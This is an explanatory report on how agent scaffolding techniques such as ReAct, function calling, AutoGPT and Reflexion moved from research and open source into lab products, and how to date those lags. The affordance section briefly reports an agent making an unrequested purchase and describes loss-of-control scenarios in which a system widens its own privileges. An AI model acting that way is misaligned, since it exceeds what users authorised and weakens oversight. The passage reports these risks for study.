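# How quickly open-source agent scaffolding techniques reach frontier commercial products

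## Agent scaffolds and how to date their arrival in products

An agent scaffold, also called a harness or wrapper, is the software around a language model that turns it into an agent, a system that can search files, run commands, keep notes and work on a task over many steps. Since 2021, researchers, hobbyists and open-source developers have published many scaffolding techniques. Commercial products from the companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have often come to work in much the same way.

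A scaffold determines what a model can act on, such as a folder, a web browser or a bank card. How long scaffolding techniques took to move from open-source projects to commercial products therefore helps show how early people can see new capabilities coming. If hobby projects are usually a year ahead of products, anyone who watches them gets about a year's notice of what mass-market AI systems will be able to do. If the gap is a few weeks, or if the labs tend to get there first, watching hobby projects gives little or no warning.

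### What a scaffold adds

A language model alone turns text into more text. Grootendorst (2026) stresses in *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* that it is also stateless, meaning it retains nothing between calls. If asked to fix a broken program, the model can write a plausible repair, but it cannot open the file or check whether the repair works. The scaffold adds these missing abilities, and it can be small. Grootendorst's teaching version has about 600 lines of code.

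The core of an agent scaffold is the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's open-source coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that the scaffold run a named function. For example, a call to Codex's "shell" function contains the command to execute and, optionally, a working directory and a time limit. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model answers without a tool call. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) summarizes this as running tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

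Since the model keeps no memory between calls, the scaffold has to resend the history at every step, so the prompt keeps growing. The model's context window limits how much text it can process in one call, including its own output, and a task with hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Scaffolds then compact the history by replacing the older part with a summary, which loses detail. Anthropic warns developers that instructions from early in a session may be lost, and advises them to put lasting rules in a file that the scaffold inserts into every request.

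Files of this kind are the simplest form of memory. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also writes notes for itself as it works. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes, whichever comes first, at the start of each later session.

The scaffold also controls permissions. A tool call is a request that the scaffold can carry out, refuse or refer to the user. After a refusal, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. Anthropic says the model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. A scaffold's restrictions may not cover every tool. When Bolin wrote, the Codex sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can reach, applied to Codex's own shell tool, but tools that users connected from elsewhere had to enforce their own limits.

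Finally, a scaffold can let one agent start others, called sub-agents. A sub-agent is a separate model session that handles part of a task in its own context window. It returns only its final response, which adds a summary to the main session's context instead of the full record of the work.

For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. Seven used a plain ReAct-type loop, a prompt pattern that alternates reasoning with actions. The number of tools ranged from none to 37, but every agent that let the model choose its own actions could read, search, edit and execute code. Eleven of the 13 combined several kinds of loop. This makes it hard to date a technique's arrival in a product, because the technique seldom appears as a separate, labelled part.

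The choice of scaffold matters commercially. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared the same models under different scaffolds on a public leaderboard. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Other changes made some models worse. Most of the comparisons were between a scaffold built for one benchmark and a single general-purpose one, so the hundredfold figure is a poor guide to the typical gain. Still, it suggests why a lab would monitor other people's scaffolds.

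### One task, turn by turn

Anthropic's developer documentation follows a short session in which a user asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in a source file called auth.ts. In the first turn the model requests a shell command that runs the project's tests. The scaffold executes it and returns the output, which shows three failures. In the second turn the model asks to read auth.ts and the file of tests that goes with it, and the scaffold places the contents of both in the prompt. In the third it requests an edit to auth.ts and then another test run. All three tests pass. The fourth turn contains only text, a short report that the bug is fixed, and since it contains no tool call the loop stops there. (Anthropic calls each pass through the loop a turn. OpenAI uses the word for the whole exchange, from the user's request to the final answer.)

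Small changes to the scaffold would alter this session considerably, even with the same model. With a limit of two turns, the session would have ended before the edit. Without the shell tool, the model would have had to guess from the code which tests failed. Under Claude Code's manual permission setting, which requires approval for edits and shell commands, the user could have received three approval requests. Under its automatic setting, a classifier reviews actions and blocks risky ones, so the user would probably have received none.

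### Which dates count

Five dates can mark a technique's progress into ordinary use. The first is when it is first described, which may be in a paper, a blog post or a forum comment. The second is when its first usable public version appears, meaning the first code or complete set of prompts that a stranger can run on their own task. The other three are when the lab releases it in preview, makes it generally available and, for some features, turns it on by default.

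Preview means release to a limited or warned group of users, and general availability means release to all customers of a tier. Anthropic's *Features overview* makes a similar distinction. Its "beta" features are released to gather feedback, may have a waiting list, and may change or be withdrawn, while generally available features are stable and fully supported. The same document says that a feature may skip stages and that a beta may not be publicly announced. Some techniques therefore have no preview date, and for an unannounced beta, the earliest date an outsider can find will be too late.

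The stages of a release can be many months apart. Agent Skills are stored sets of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task calls for them. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record that they left beta on the company's API (the interface through which other programs call the model) on 19 August 2026. The beta version's label is dated 2 October 2025, ten and a half months earlier. The Files API left beta on the same day, and its beta label is from April 2025. These labels date a version of the interface, so they may differ from the launch date by days or weeks, but they show roughly how long the gap was.

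Auto mode in Claude Code has a nearly complete set of dates, and they support at least four defensible answers to when it arrived, spread over seven months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the automatic permission setting on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers, and a later note on the same announcement gives 10 July as the date of general availability. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that the setting would soon be on by default for the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. An update of 22 October extended the default to most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team from the following week.

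A technique's lag is the time from its first usable public version to its first release in a lab product, including previews. A lab product is one offered by a company that trains frontier models, which excludes products from start-ups that build on another company's model.

We measure the lag from the release of running code to the product preview. We start with code because it shows that the technique works at least some of the time with existing models, while a paper can propose something that no model of its day could do. We end with the preview because it shows that the lab has built the feature and let outsiders use it. Later dates are better measures of exposure, since a default setting reaches people who never open the settings menu, and they may matter more than the lag for questions of risk.

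The choice of dates changes the measured delay a lot. Suppose a student invents a technique in which an agent tries each command on a copy of the user's files before running it on the originals. The student describes it in a paper on 1 March 2024 and publishes working code on 1 June. A lab offers it to a waiting list on 1 December 2024, opens it to all paying customers on 1 June 2025 and turns it on by default on 1 December 2025.

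| Months from | to preview | to general availability | to on by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| the paper | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| the working code | **6** | 12 | 18 |

The lag is six months, but the same facts give 21 months if you count from the paper to the default setting. People can also disagree about what counts as "usable". If the student's code crashed on most machines and a stranger published a repaired copy in September, the lag falls to three months.

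Some lags are negative. If a lab ships a technique in March and the first public code appears in July, the lag is minus four months. A lab's own open-source tool, such as Codex CLI, counts as a lab product, so a technique that first appears there has a lag of zero. Anyone who starts from a list of famous open-source projects and checks when labs adopted their techniques will miss the negative cases and conclude that open source always leads.

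Leaving out censored cases, meaning techniques that had not reached any lab product by the closing date, distorts the estimated lag in the other direction. Only a minimum lag is known for these techniques. Suppose three techniques took 4, 6 and 8 months and two more have waited 20 and 30 months so far. The average lag is 6 months without the two that are still waiting and at least 13.6 months with them. The median of all five is safer to use, because it stays at 8 months however long the last two take.

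### Three routes into a product

The same dates can result from different events. A lab's engineers may have studied the open project and copied it. The lab may have hired the project's author, who then built the product version. Or the lab may have reached the idea independently, perhaps because a new model had just made it workable and several groups noticed around the same time.

For a forecaster, whether labs copy open-source projects or work independently matters more than the length of the lag. If labs copy, the project helps cause the product, so a popular new project is a useful early sign of a similar product. If labs work independently, better models lead to both the project and the product, and the hobbyist publishes first mainly because a hobbyist has no release process. The lag then measures the length of the lab's release process, and would shrink if the lab released faster,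 even if nothing changed in open source. Hiring a project's developers is an intermediate case that depends on what a few people decide to do.

Three kinds of evidence can help distinguish the routes. The plainest is acknowledgement, which may be credit in a launch post, a licence notice, or a name or file format adopted unchanged. Claude Code, for example, can read AGENTS.md, an instruction file that developers write for other coding agents, in place of its own CLAUDE.md. The second is hiring dates. An author who joined a year before the preview may well have built it, but one who joined two weeks before is very unlikely to have done so. The third is internal dates from code histories, interviews or court papers, which are the best evidence for independent invention if they fall before the open project became public.

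Outsiders can see much more of this at some labs than at others. Codex CLI is open source, and Bolin points readers to the public discussions and code changes that record many of its design decisions. Anthropic distributes Claude Code as a compiled program without published source, so Rombaut had to leave it out of his study, although Gundlach and colleagues mention an accidental leak of its scaffold in March 2026. Companies also have few reasons to advertise what they borrowed, so a missing acknowledgement is weak evidence that they borrowed nothing, and the right entry under "route" is "unknown" for many techniques.

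### Why an affordance can be dangerous when the model has not changed

An affordance is a means of action that a system is given, such as network access, a payment method or the power to start other agents. The term came to AI safety from the psychology of perception. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, published by the evaluation group Apollo Research in 2023, uses it to distinguish three kinds of capability. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do with any possible set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using those affordances to obtain more. For example, adding two six-digit numbers is a reachable capability for a model that cannot do it unaided but can browse the web and find an online calculator.

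A new affordance leaves absolute capabilities unchanged but expands the other two kinds, so the potential for harm can rise suddenly without retraining. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), also from Apollo Research, gives the example of a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials. It could assign itself computing resources or widen its own privileges. The same model might have written the necessary commands before it had this access, but nothing would have executed them.

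A weak model gains little from a scaffold. Sharkey and colleagues judged in 2023 that models were too unreliable to make full use of scaffolds, but expected slightly better ones to manage it. An affordance that was harmless at launch can therefore become dangerous when the company puts a stronger model behind the same product. Affordances and capabilities also partly overlap, because the prompts inside a scaffold give the model skills, which Sharkey and colleagues count as a change in capability.

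*The Loss of Control Playbook* also separates affordances from permissions. A system may have technical access to a social media site but be allowed only to read posts there, not publish them. Training alone may not enforce such a limit. OpenAI trained Operator, its web-browsing agent, to ask before purchases, but the *Playbook* recounts that it bought an item when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. A scaffold that refuses to execute unapproved payments is a firmer barrier. Each risky affordance therefore needs two dates, one for when a product could first take the action and another for when it could first do so without asking anyone.

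## 2021 to mid-2023: tool use moves from prompts into lab products

In December 2021 OpenAI published WebGPT, a research prototype that used a version of its GPT-3 model to answer questions by browsing the web. Facebook AI Research had connected a language model to a search engine about six months earlier. WebGPT was closer to a modern agent because the model chose every step of a browsing session that could last up to 100 actions.

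*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) already describes an agent loop, in which a model uses a text-only browser. At each step, the scaffold gave the model a written summary that included the question and the visible part of the current page. The model had to reply with one command from a short list, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling, or quoting a passage for later use. The scaffold carried out the command and sent the model a new summary. When the model ended the session, the scaffold gave it the question and the saved quotations and prompted it for an answer. Unlike Codex CLI, which resends the history, WebGPT started each step with an empty context, so the model had no memory beyond the summary.

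GPT-3 could not produce the browser's commands in the right format without extra training. OpenAI recorded about 6,000 sessions in which human demonstrators answered questions with the same browser, and fine-tuned (further trained) the model on them. It also collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers, and used most of them to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best system generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one the second model ranked highest. Human judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

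OpenAI released comparison data but not the browsing model, and few hobbyists could have collected the thousands of demonstrations needed to build their own. OpenAI judged the model far from capable enough to use its web access dangerously, but expected the risk to grow as models became more capable.

### Teaching by example in the prompt

Prompting could teach a model a format with far fewer resources. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed a few solved problems in the prompt, with the working written out. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. A standard prompt gives only the answer, 11, while a chain-of-thought prompt also shows that two cans hold six balls and 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It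 answered 27 after the standard prompt, but after the chain-of-thought prompt it wrote out the steps and correctly answered 9.

Eight such examples more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. PaLM was Google's largest language model at the time. The method helped only once models reached around 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The written steps themselves seem to matter. When Wei and colleagues had the model print a row of dots instead, or give its reasoning after the answer, it did about as well as with no reasoning.

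Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions by another Google model and found that 46% were almost right apart from a minor mistake, such as an arithmetic error or a missing step. A calculator would have prevented some of these mistakes, but a model that only writes out its reasoning can't use one or look up a fact it has wrong.

### ReAct

Yao, Zhao and colleagues at Princeton and Google combined written reasoning with actions in *ReAct* (October 2022). They start from an agent that picks each action from a fixed set, based on a context containing everything that has happened so far. ReAct expands that set to include writing a "thought", which can be any text. A thought has no effect on the outside world and brings back no result, but it joins the context and so influences later choices. The original actions, such as searching, bring back observations, which also join the context.

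In the text, this becomes a repeating pattern of three labelled lines: thought, action and observation. The model writes the first two. The scaffold must then stop the model and paste in the real result, or the model would make up the observation.

For questions of fact, the model could take three actions. "Search" returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, or five similar titles if the article didn't exist. "Lookup" found the next sentence containing a given phrase, and "finish" submitted an answer. The researchers left PaLM unchanged and put six hand-written examples in its prompt. The table follows one example, which asks for the elevation range of the area into which the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (a period of mountain building) extends.

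| Step | Thought, in brief | Action | Observation, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the area first, then its elevation | Search[Colorado orogeny] | A period of mountain building in and around Colorado |
| 2 | No mention of the eastern sector, so look for it | Lookup[eastern sector] | It extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | Now find how high the High Plains are | Search[High Plains] | The name has two meanings |
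| 4 | The American region is the right one | Search[High Plains (United States)] | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 ft |
| 5 | That answers the question | Finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | None, and the loop ends |

The third search returns an ambiguous name, and the model addresses the ambiguity in its thought at step 4. A system limited to one search, or to searches fixed in advance, could not do this.

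The researchers tested ReAct on four benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and in Fever the model judges whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. ALFWorld is a text game of household chores, and WebShop is a simulated shop with 1.18 million products. The figures are percentages of correct answers or completed tasks.

| Method | HotpotQA | Fever | ALFWorld | WebShop |
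|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 | – | – |
| Reasoning only (chain of thought) | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |
| Best mix of ReAct and chain of thought | 35.1 | 64.6 | – | – |
| Best system trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 | 37 | 29.1 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning alone (chain of thought), and trained systems were far ahead on both sets of factual questions. The best prompting results came from switching between the two methods, for example using chain of thought when ReAct ran out of steps. In a sample of HotpotQA runs that Yao and colleagues labelled by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors, including repeating the same thoughts and actions, accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, and unhelpful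 search results for another 23%.

ReAct's results were much stronger on the two interactive tasks. With one or two examples in the prompt, it beat systems trained on thousands. The 71% on ALFWorld is the best result from six prompts. The average was 57%, and the worst result, 48%, was still above the best result for actions alone.

Researchers disagree about whether the thoughts account for ReAct's performance. *ReAct*'s comparison with actions alone suggests that they do. A Google blog post with the same title (Yao and Cao, 2022) also shows a failed ALFWorld run that succeeded after a person edited two of the model's thoughts. But *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance on tasks like ALFWorld to how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the task. In its experiments, neither mixing thoughts with actions nor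 the content of the thoughts explained the performance, and trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, could lower it. If that is right, the valuable part of ReAct was the loop of actions and observations, which WebGPT already had.

Outsiders could not use PaLM, but they could try the method with GPT-3, which was available to anyone through OpenAI's paid API. The researchers published their prompts in full and posted code for GPT-3, which did slightly better than PaLM, completing 78% of the ALFWorld tasks. October 2022 is therefore a fair date for the first usable public version, although the code may have followed the paper by some weeks.

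### Toolformer and LangChain

ReAct teaches the model to use tools again in every prompt. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, February 2023), by a team mostly from Meta, instead trained the model to use them. The team had GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, propose places in ordinary web text where a tool call might help. They then ran each proposed call and checked whether the result made the text that followed easier to predict.

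The team kept a call only if including the call and its result lowered the model's prediction error on the next few words by at least a set threshold. The baseline was the smaller of two errors, one with no call and one with the call but no result. Suppose a text says that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. A calculator call that returns 0.29 just before "29%" makes that figure easy to predict, so the call is kept. The team then fine-tuned GPT-J on the same text with the useful calls inserted. People had to write only a handful of examples for each tool.

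The trained model could use a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search and a question-answering system. On three sets of incomplete factual statements, it beat the best other version of GPT-J by 5 to 19 percentage points and outscored GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. However, Schick and colleagues allowed only one tool call per input, to keep the model from calling tools endlessly. The Colorado question needs four lookups in sequence, so this version of Toolformer could not have worked through it. Adding a tool also required another round of training.

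Developers mostly took the prompting route, many of them with LangChain. Chase (2025), in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, recalls starting it in autumn 2022 as a side project of perhaps 800 lines of code. He had seen developers at meetups building similar things with language models and packaged the common patterns. LangChain dates its first version to 24 October 2022 and its first general-purpose agents, based on ReAct, to December.

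Developers using LangChain supplied tools and a description of each, and the library supplied the prompt, the loop and a parser, code that extracts the tool call from the model's text. The model wrote its calls in JSON, a text format for labelled data, and a formatting error could make the parser fail and stop the agent. *Commit Graph*, a copy of the project's change log, lists six ready-made agent types on 3 April 2023, five with ReAct in their names. Contrary Research, which profiles technology companies for investors, reports that the project's stars on the code-hosting site GitHub rose from 5,000 in February 2023 to 18,000 in April. OpenAI launched its first tools for ChatGPT between those two counts.

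### ChatGPT plugins

OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins on 23 March 2023 and began admitting users and developers from a waiting list. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), a developer connected a web service by writing a specification of the requests it accepted and a short file, called a manifest, that introduced it. The manifest contained separate descriptions of the service for people and for the model. OpenAI's example manifest described a to-do list to the model as an app for managing a user's to-dos.

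When a user turned on a plugin, ChatGPT's scaffold placed the plugin's documentation in the prompt, and the model could request a call to the service. As in LangChain, the model learned about each tool from the prompt, so adding one required no retraining. Twelve companies, including Expedia, Slack and Wolfram, built the first plugins. OpenAI hosted two more, a web browser and a code interpreter. Among other safety limits at launch, the browser could only retrieve pages, so ChatGPT could not yet fill in forms.

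OpenAI listed its own WebGPT first among the work that motivated the browser, followed by systems from DeepMind, Facebook and Google. It added that many developers were already experimenting with similar ideas, and linked to four examples. The contributors listed for plugins include at least three of WebGPT's 18 authors: Jacob Hilton, Christina Kim and John Schulman.

### Function calling

Plugins worked only inside ChatGPT. On 13 June 2023, OpenAI offered developers a similar mechanism for their own programs. *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced a request field called `functions`, in which a developer describes each available function in JSON Schema, a standard way to specify what JSON must contain. OpenAI had fine-tuned new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to detect when a request needs a function and to write the arguments in the specified form.

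In one of OpenAI's examples, the developer of a weather app describes a function named `get_current_weather` that takes a location and a unit, either Celsius or Fahrenheit. When a user asks about the weather in Boston, the model returns a tool call for Boston. The developer's program, which is the scaffold, queries the weather service and sends the result back to the model. OpenAI advised developers to have users confirm actions such as sending an email or making a purchase.

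Willison wrote the same day that this was "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern", with models fine-tuned to execute it. Most of the parts do line up:

| In a ReAct prompt | In function calling, June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Worked examples that show the available actions | `functions`, with a name, description and argument schema for each |
| Thought | No separate field |
| Action, such as Search | `name`, inside the model's `function_call` |
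| Text in brackets, such as Colorado orogeny | `arguments`, inside `function_call`, as JSON |
| Observation | A new message containing the function's result |
| Finish, with the answer | An ordinary text reply without a function call |

Willison's comparison fits the loop well but the reasoning less well, since the interface has no counterpart to the thought. A model could still write text before a call, but the format didn't require it. The interface also draws partly on the approach in *Toolformer*, because models learned how to write a call through training instead of from worked examples. The descriptions of individual tools stayed in the request, so developers could add new tools without training the model.

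Open-source projects soon adopted function calling in turn. LangChain made it the preferred method for tool calls, replacing the parsing of JSON from the model's text. (LangChain's own timeline dates the release of function calling to March 2023, three months too early, perhaps through confusion with plugins.) By 2025 Chase was describing the tool-calling loop as "synonymous with 'agents'". The written format of thoughts and actions also survived. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), on AI for 3D printing, still describes it and cites the visibility of each reasoning step as an advantage.

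### Code Interpreter

Code Interpreter, the second plugin that OpenAI hosted, let ChatGPT write Python code and run it in an isolated environment without internet access. Each session lasted as long as the conversation, up to a time limit, so later code could build on earlier results. Users could upload files and download the output. OpenAI found the tool especially useful for mathematics, data analysis and converting files.

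The tool's alpha began with the plugin launch in March 2023. About three and a half months later, in early July, OpenAI started rolling it out as a beta to all subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, its paid tier.

PAL (Program-aided Language Models) and Program of Thoughts, both published in November 2022, had already described the basic idea. In both, the model answers a maths question by writing a short Python program, which an ordinary interpreter runs. This removes the arithmetic slips that Wei and colleagues had found in chain-of-thought answers. Code Interpreter's alpha came out about four months later and did more than either method, since it kept its state between runs and handled users' files. OpenAI had also run model-written Python in a sandbox in 2021 to grade Codex, its first model for writing code, so the dates alone are not enough to show that it took the idea from the papers.

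### Eight months from ReAct to function calling

OpenAI released function calling on 13 June 2023, about eight months after the ReAct paper appeared in October 2022. The gap is shorter if measured from a different start or to a different finish. LangChain's first ReAct agents appeared only six months before function calling, and ChatGPT plugins, a lab product released in preview, came about five and a half months after the paper. Function calling is the better match for ReAct because it gave developers every part of the loop except the thought, while OpenAI published little about how ChatGPT handled a series of plugin calls. But someone who regards ReAct as just a way to let a model choose tools could reasonably prefer the plugin figure.

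Simple copying probably doesn't explain either figure. WebGPT had a working loop of commands and results ten months before ReAct, and ReAct compares its own actions-only baseline to WebGPT. ReAct added a written thought to that loop, and function calling does not require one. OpenAI credited WebGPT when it launched plugins, and some of the same people worked on both. Most of the researchers behind ReAct worked at Google, so it was not a hobby project either.

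Open source may have had more influence on the form of the product. When OpenAI designed function calling, developers had already spent months using LangChain's breakable parser to extract JSON tool calls from model output. OpenAI knew that developers were building such systems, and it presented function calling as a more reliable way to connect its models to tools. This is consistent with OpenAI responding to its customers' difficulties, but no acknowledgement or internal date confirms it. The route is best recorded as independent for web browsing and unknown for function calling.

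The early warning that ChatGPT would gain tools came from a lab's own research. Reading the WebGPT paper would have given someone fifteen months' notice, compared with a few months from following only public code.

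## 2023: AutoGPT, BabyAGI and the first self-directed loops

Early in 2023, an agent built with LangChain or ChatGPT plugins worked on one request and then stopped until the user sent another. That spring, two programmers outside the labs each published a program that gave a model a broad goal and let it repeatedly choose its own next task, with no fixed end. Toran Bruce Richards, who runs a software company in Edinburgh, published AutoGPT (then spelled Auto-GPT) on 30 March. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, published BabyAGI on 2 April.

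Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reported that Nakajima had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company. A friend suggested the name BabyAGI, after artificial general intelligence (AGI), but Nakajima did not mean it as a claim about the program.

The timing suggests that GPT-4 prompted both projects. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists Richards's repository as created on 16 March, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, a newsletter article from that April, describes the two projects as independently developed. But GPT-4 can't have been strictly necessary, because BabyAGI also ran on the older GPT-3.5.

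### BabyAGI's task list

BabyAGI keeps a list of tasks and makes three requests to the model on each pass. An early copy of the repository, *babyagi*, includes Nakajima's description of the cycle, which comes to this:

```
tasks = [first task]
repeat forever:
    task    = take the first item off tasks
    context = stored results that are relevant to task
    result  = model("do this task", objective, context, task)
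    store result
    tasks   = tasks + model("what new tasks follow?", objective, result, tasks)
    tasks   = model("put these in order of priority", objective, tasks)
```

The loop has no test for whether it has met the objective. The list can also grow faster than the program works through it. If every finished task leads to three new ones, a list that starts with one task has 21 after ten passes.

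The first version of BabyAGI handled each task only by asking the model for text. If the task was to phone a supplier, the program stored whatever the model wrote in response. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* says that the agent can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". LangChain and other developers soon made versions that could act on the internet.

Nakajima's BabyAGI script had 140 lines, of which 105 were code. AutoGPT had about 7,300 lines by the time Latent Space compared the two. Kahn listed LangChain among the components of such programs, but Latent Space found that neither project used it. Both projects used existing models through an API and involved no training.

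AutoGPT and BabyAGI spread very quickly. Within a few weeks, AutoGPT was the top trending project on GitHub and a top trend on Twitter, and other people had built extensions, copies and visual tools for both programs. Ecosyste.ms counted 161,310 GitHub stars for AutoGPT in April 2024, but stars measure interest rather than use, since someone can star a project without running it.

### Inside AutoGPT

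*AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023) reproduces the full text that AutoGPT sent to the model on 18 April 2023, as captured by a programmer studying how it worked. The prompt first gives the model a role, "Entrepreneur-GPT", and three goals: increase net worth, grow a Twitter account, and develop and manage several businesses. The model must make decisions without asking the user for help, and must save important information to files because its short-term memory holds only about 4,000 words. The prompt then lists 19 commands.

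| Purpose | Commands |
|---|---|
| Web | Search Google; open a page and answer a question about it |
| Files | Write, read, append to, delete and search files |
| Code | Evaluate code, improve it, write tests, run a Python file, run a shell command |
| Other agents | Start, message, list and delete agents that run on GPT-3.5 |
| Images | Generate an image |
| Control | Do nothing; declare the task complete |

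AutoGPT required the model to reply in JSON with two parts. The first, "thoughts", had fields for an idea, the reasoning behind it, a plan, a criticism and a short summary for the user. The second named one command and its arguments. AutoGPT ran the command and started the next step. This loop is close to ReAct, with a standing plan and self-criticism added.

*Auto-GPT* (Corin, 2023) includes a run, recorded that April, with goals about investment. The model's first thought was that it needed information on the state of the financial market, so it proposed a Google search.

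AutoGPT had the same formatting trouble as the early LangChain agents. *Overview of Auto-GPT*, from Packt's book on the program, describes many errors before function calling, because GPT sometimes changed the expected syntax.

For memory, AutoGPT converted pieces of text into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. *Technical dive into AutoGPT* explains that before each step, the program searched for stored text related to the current work and added the matches to the prompt as reminders of past events. It also included as much of the recent conversation as would fit. The project called the vector store long-term memory, but a copy of its documentation from that spring, *Auto-GPT*, shows that most of the storage options erased everything when the program started. Latent Space wondered why people were using Pinecone, a commercial vector database,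 "to store like 10 things".

By default, AutoGPT stopped before every command. The user could type "y" to approve it, "y -5" to approve the next five, "n" to quit, or a comment for the model to consider. Starting the program with the `--continuous` flag turned approval off. The developers marked this mode "NOT recommended" because the program might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". They also advised people with high security needs to run it inside a virtual machine, which limits damage to the real computer.

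Within weeks of GPT-4's release, AutoGPT gave anyone with an OpenAI account an agent that could access the web, run shell commands and work unattended. Kahn listed cyberattacks, fraud, automated misinformation and unintended purchases as possible harms. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist he interviewed, thought the most immediate danger was a large accidental bill from OpenAI.

### Reflexion and Self-Refine

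AutoGPT's criticism field had a weakness. The model filled it in alongside its next command, before it could see what the command would do. A research method from the same month asked for the criticism after a failure instead. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, describe a loop with four stages:

1. The model attempts the whole task.
2. An evaluator judges the attempt. It may be a set of tests, a simple rule or another call to a model.
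3. If the attempt failed, the model reads the record and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do differently.
4. The scaffold adds this account to the prompt, and the model tries again from the start.

The model itself never changes. The scaffold keeps only the last one to three notes so they fit in the context window.

One example comes from ALFWorld, a text game of household chores on which ReAct did well. The task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp. In the first attempt, the agent picks up the mug on desk 1, where the lamp also stands, then goes to desk 2 and tries to use a lamp that isn't there. Afterwards it writes a note that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first. The second attempt succeeds in a few moves.

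For programming problems, the model wrote up to six tests of its own, ran its code against them and revised the code if any failed. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, GPT-4 with Reflexion solved 91.0% of the problems, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 alone. Part of the gain might have come from extra attempts, because Reflexion could revise its code several times before submitting an answer, while GPT-4 alone had one attempt.

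Shinn and colleagues checked this on 50 hard problems in Rust, another programming language, by removing one part of the method at a time.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 60% |
| Self-criticism and retries, no tests | 52% |
| Tests and retries, no self-criticism | 60% |
| Tests, self-criticism and retries | 68% |

Extra attempts alone didn't help here. Self-criticism without tests made the results worse because the model had no way to identify code that was already correct, and its changes broke it. With only 50 problems, each eight-point difference represents four problems, so the differences are rough estimates.

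Reflexion also needed good tests. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, it scored 77.1%, below GPT-4's 80.1%. Solutions that passed the model's own tests were wrong 16% of the time on MBPP, against about 1% on HumanEval, and a false pass ends the loop early with a wrong answer. On questions of fact, the evaluator compared each answer with the official one, which an agent at work would rarely have. In WebShop, the simulated shop, the notes didn't help, and the researchers stopped after four trials without improvement.

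*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) described a simpler version the same month. One model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it, up to four times, usually without an outside check. This raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. The gains were largest where quality is a matter of preference. In dialogue, the score for GPT-4's replies rose from 25% to 75%, while in maths it rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on maths solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, so it seldom pointed to anything to fix. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain in maths grew to more than five points.

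So a model could often improve its work if reliable feedback showed it the mistake. AutoGPT and BabyAGI usually had no such feedback, because goals like "increase net worth" don't come with tests.

### Why the loops failed

Users soon found AutoGPT repeating itself. In *AutoGPT stuck in brainstorming*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes asking it to plan advertising for a nonprofit. It drew up a sensible list of steps, then did the "researching" or "brainstorming" step more than 20 times in a row, and telling it to move on had no effect. In ALFWorld, Shinn and colleagues' scaffold had a crude safeguard against this, ending the attempt if the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or took more than 30 actions.

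Agents are more likely to repeat steps when they lose context. Once the record of a search no longer fits in the prompt, the model can recover it only from a saved file or if the vector memory happens to retrieve it. Otherwise, the model may run the same search again because nothing in the prompt shows that it was already done.

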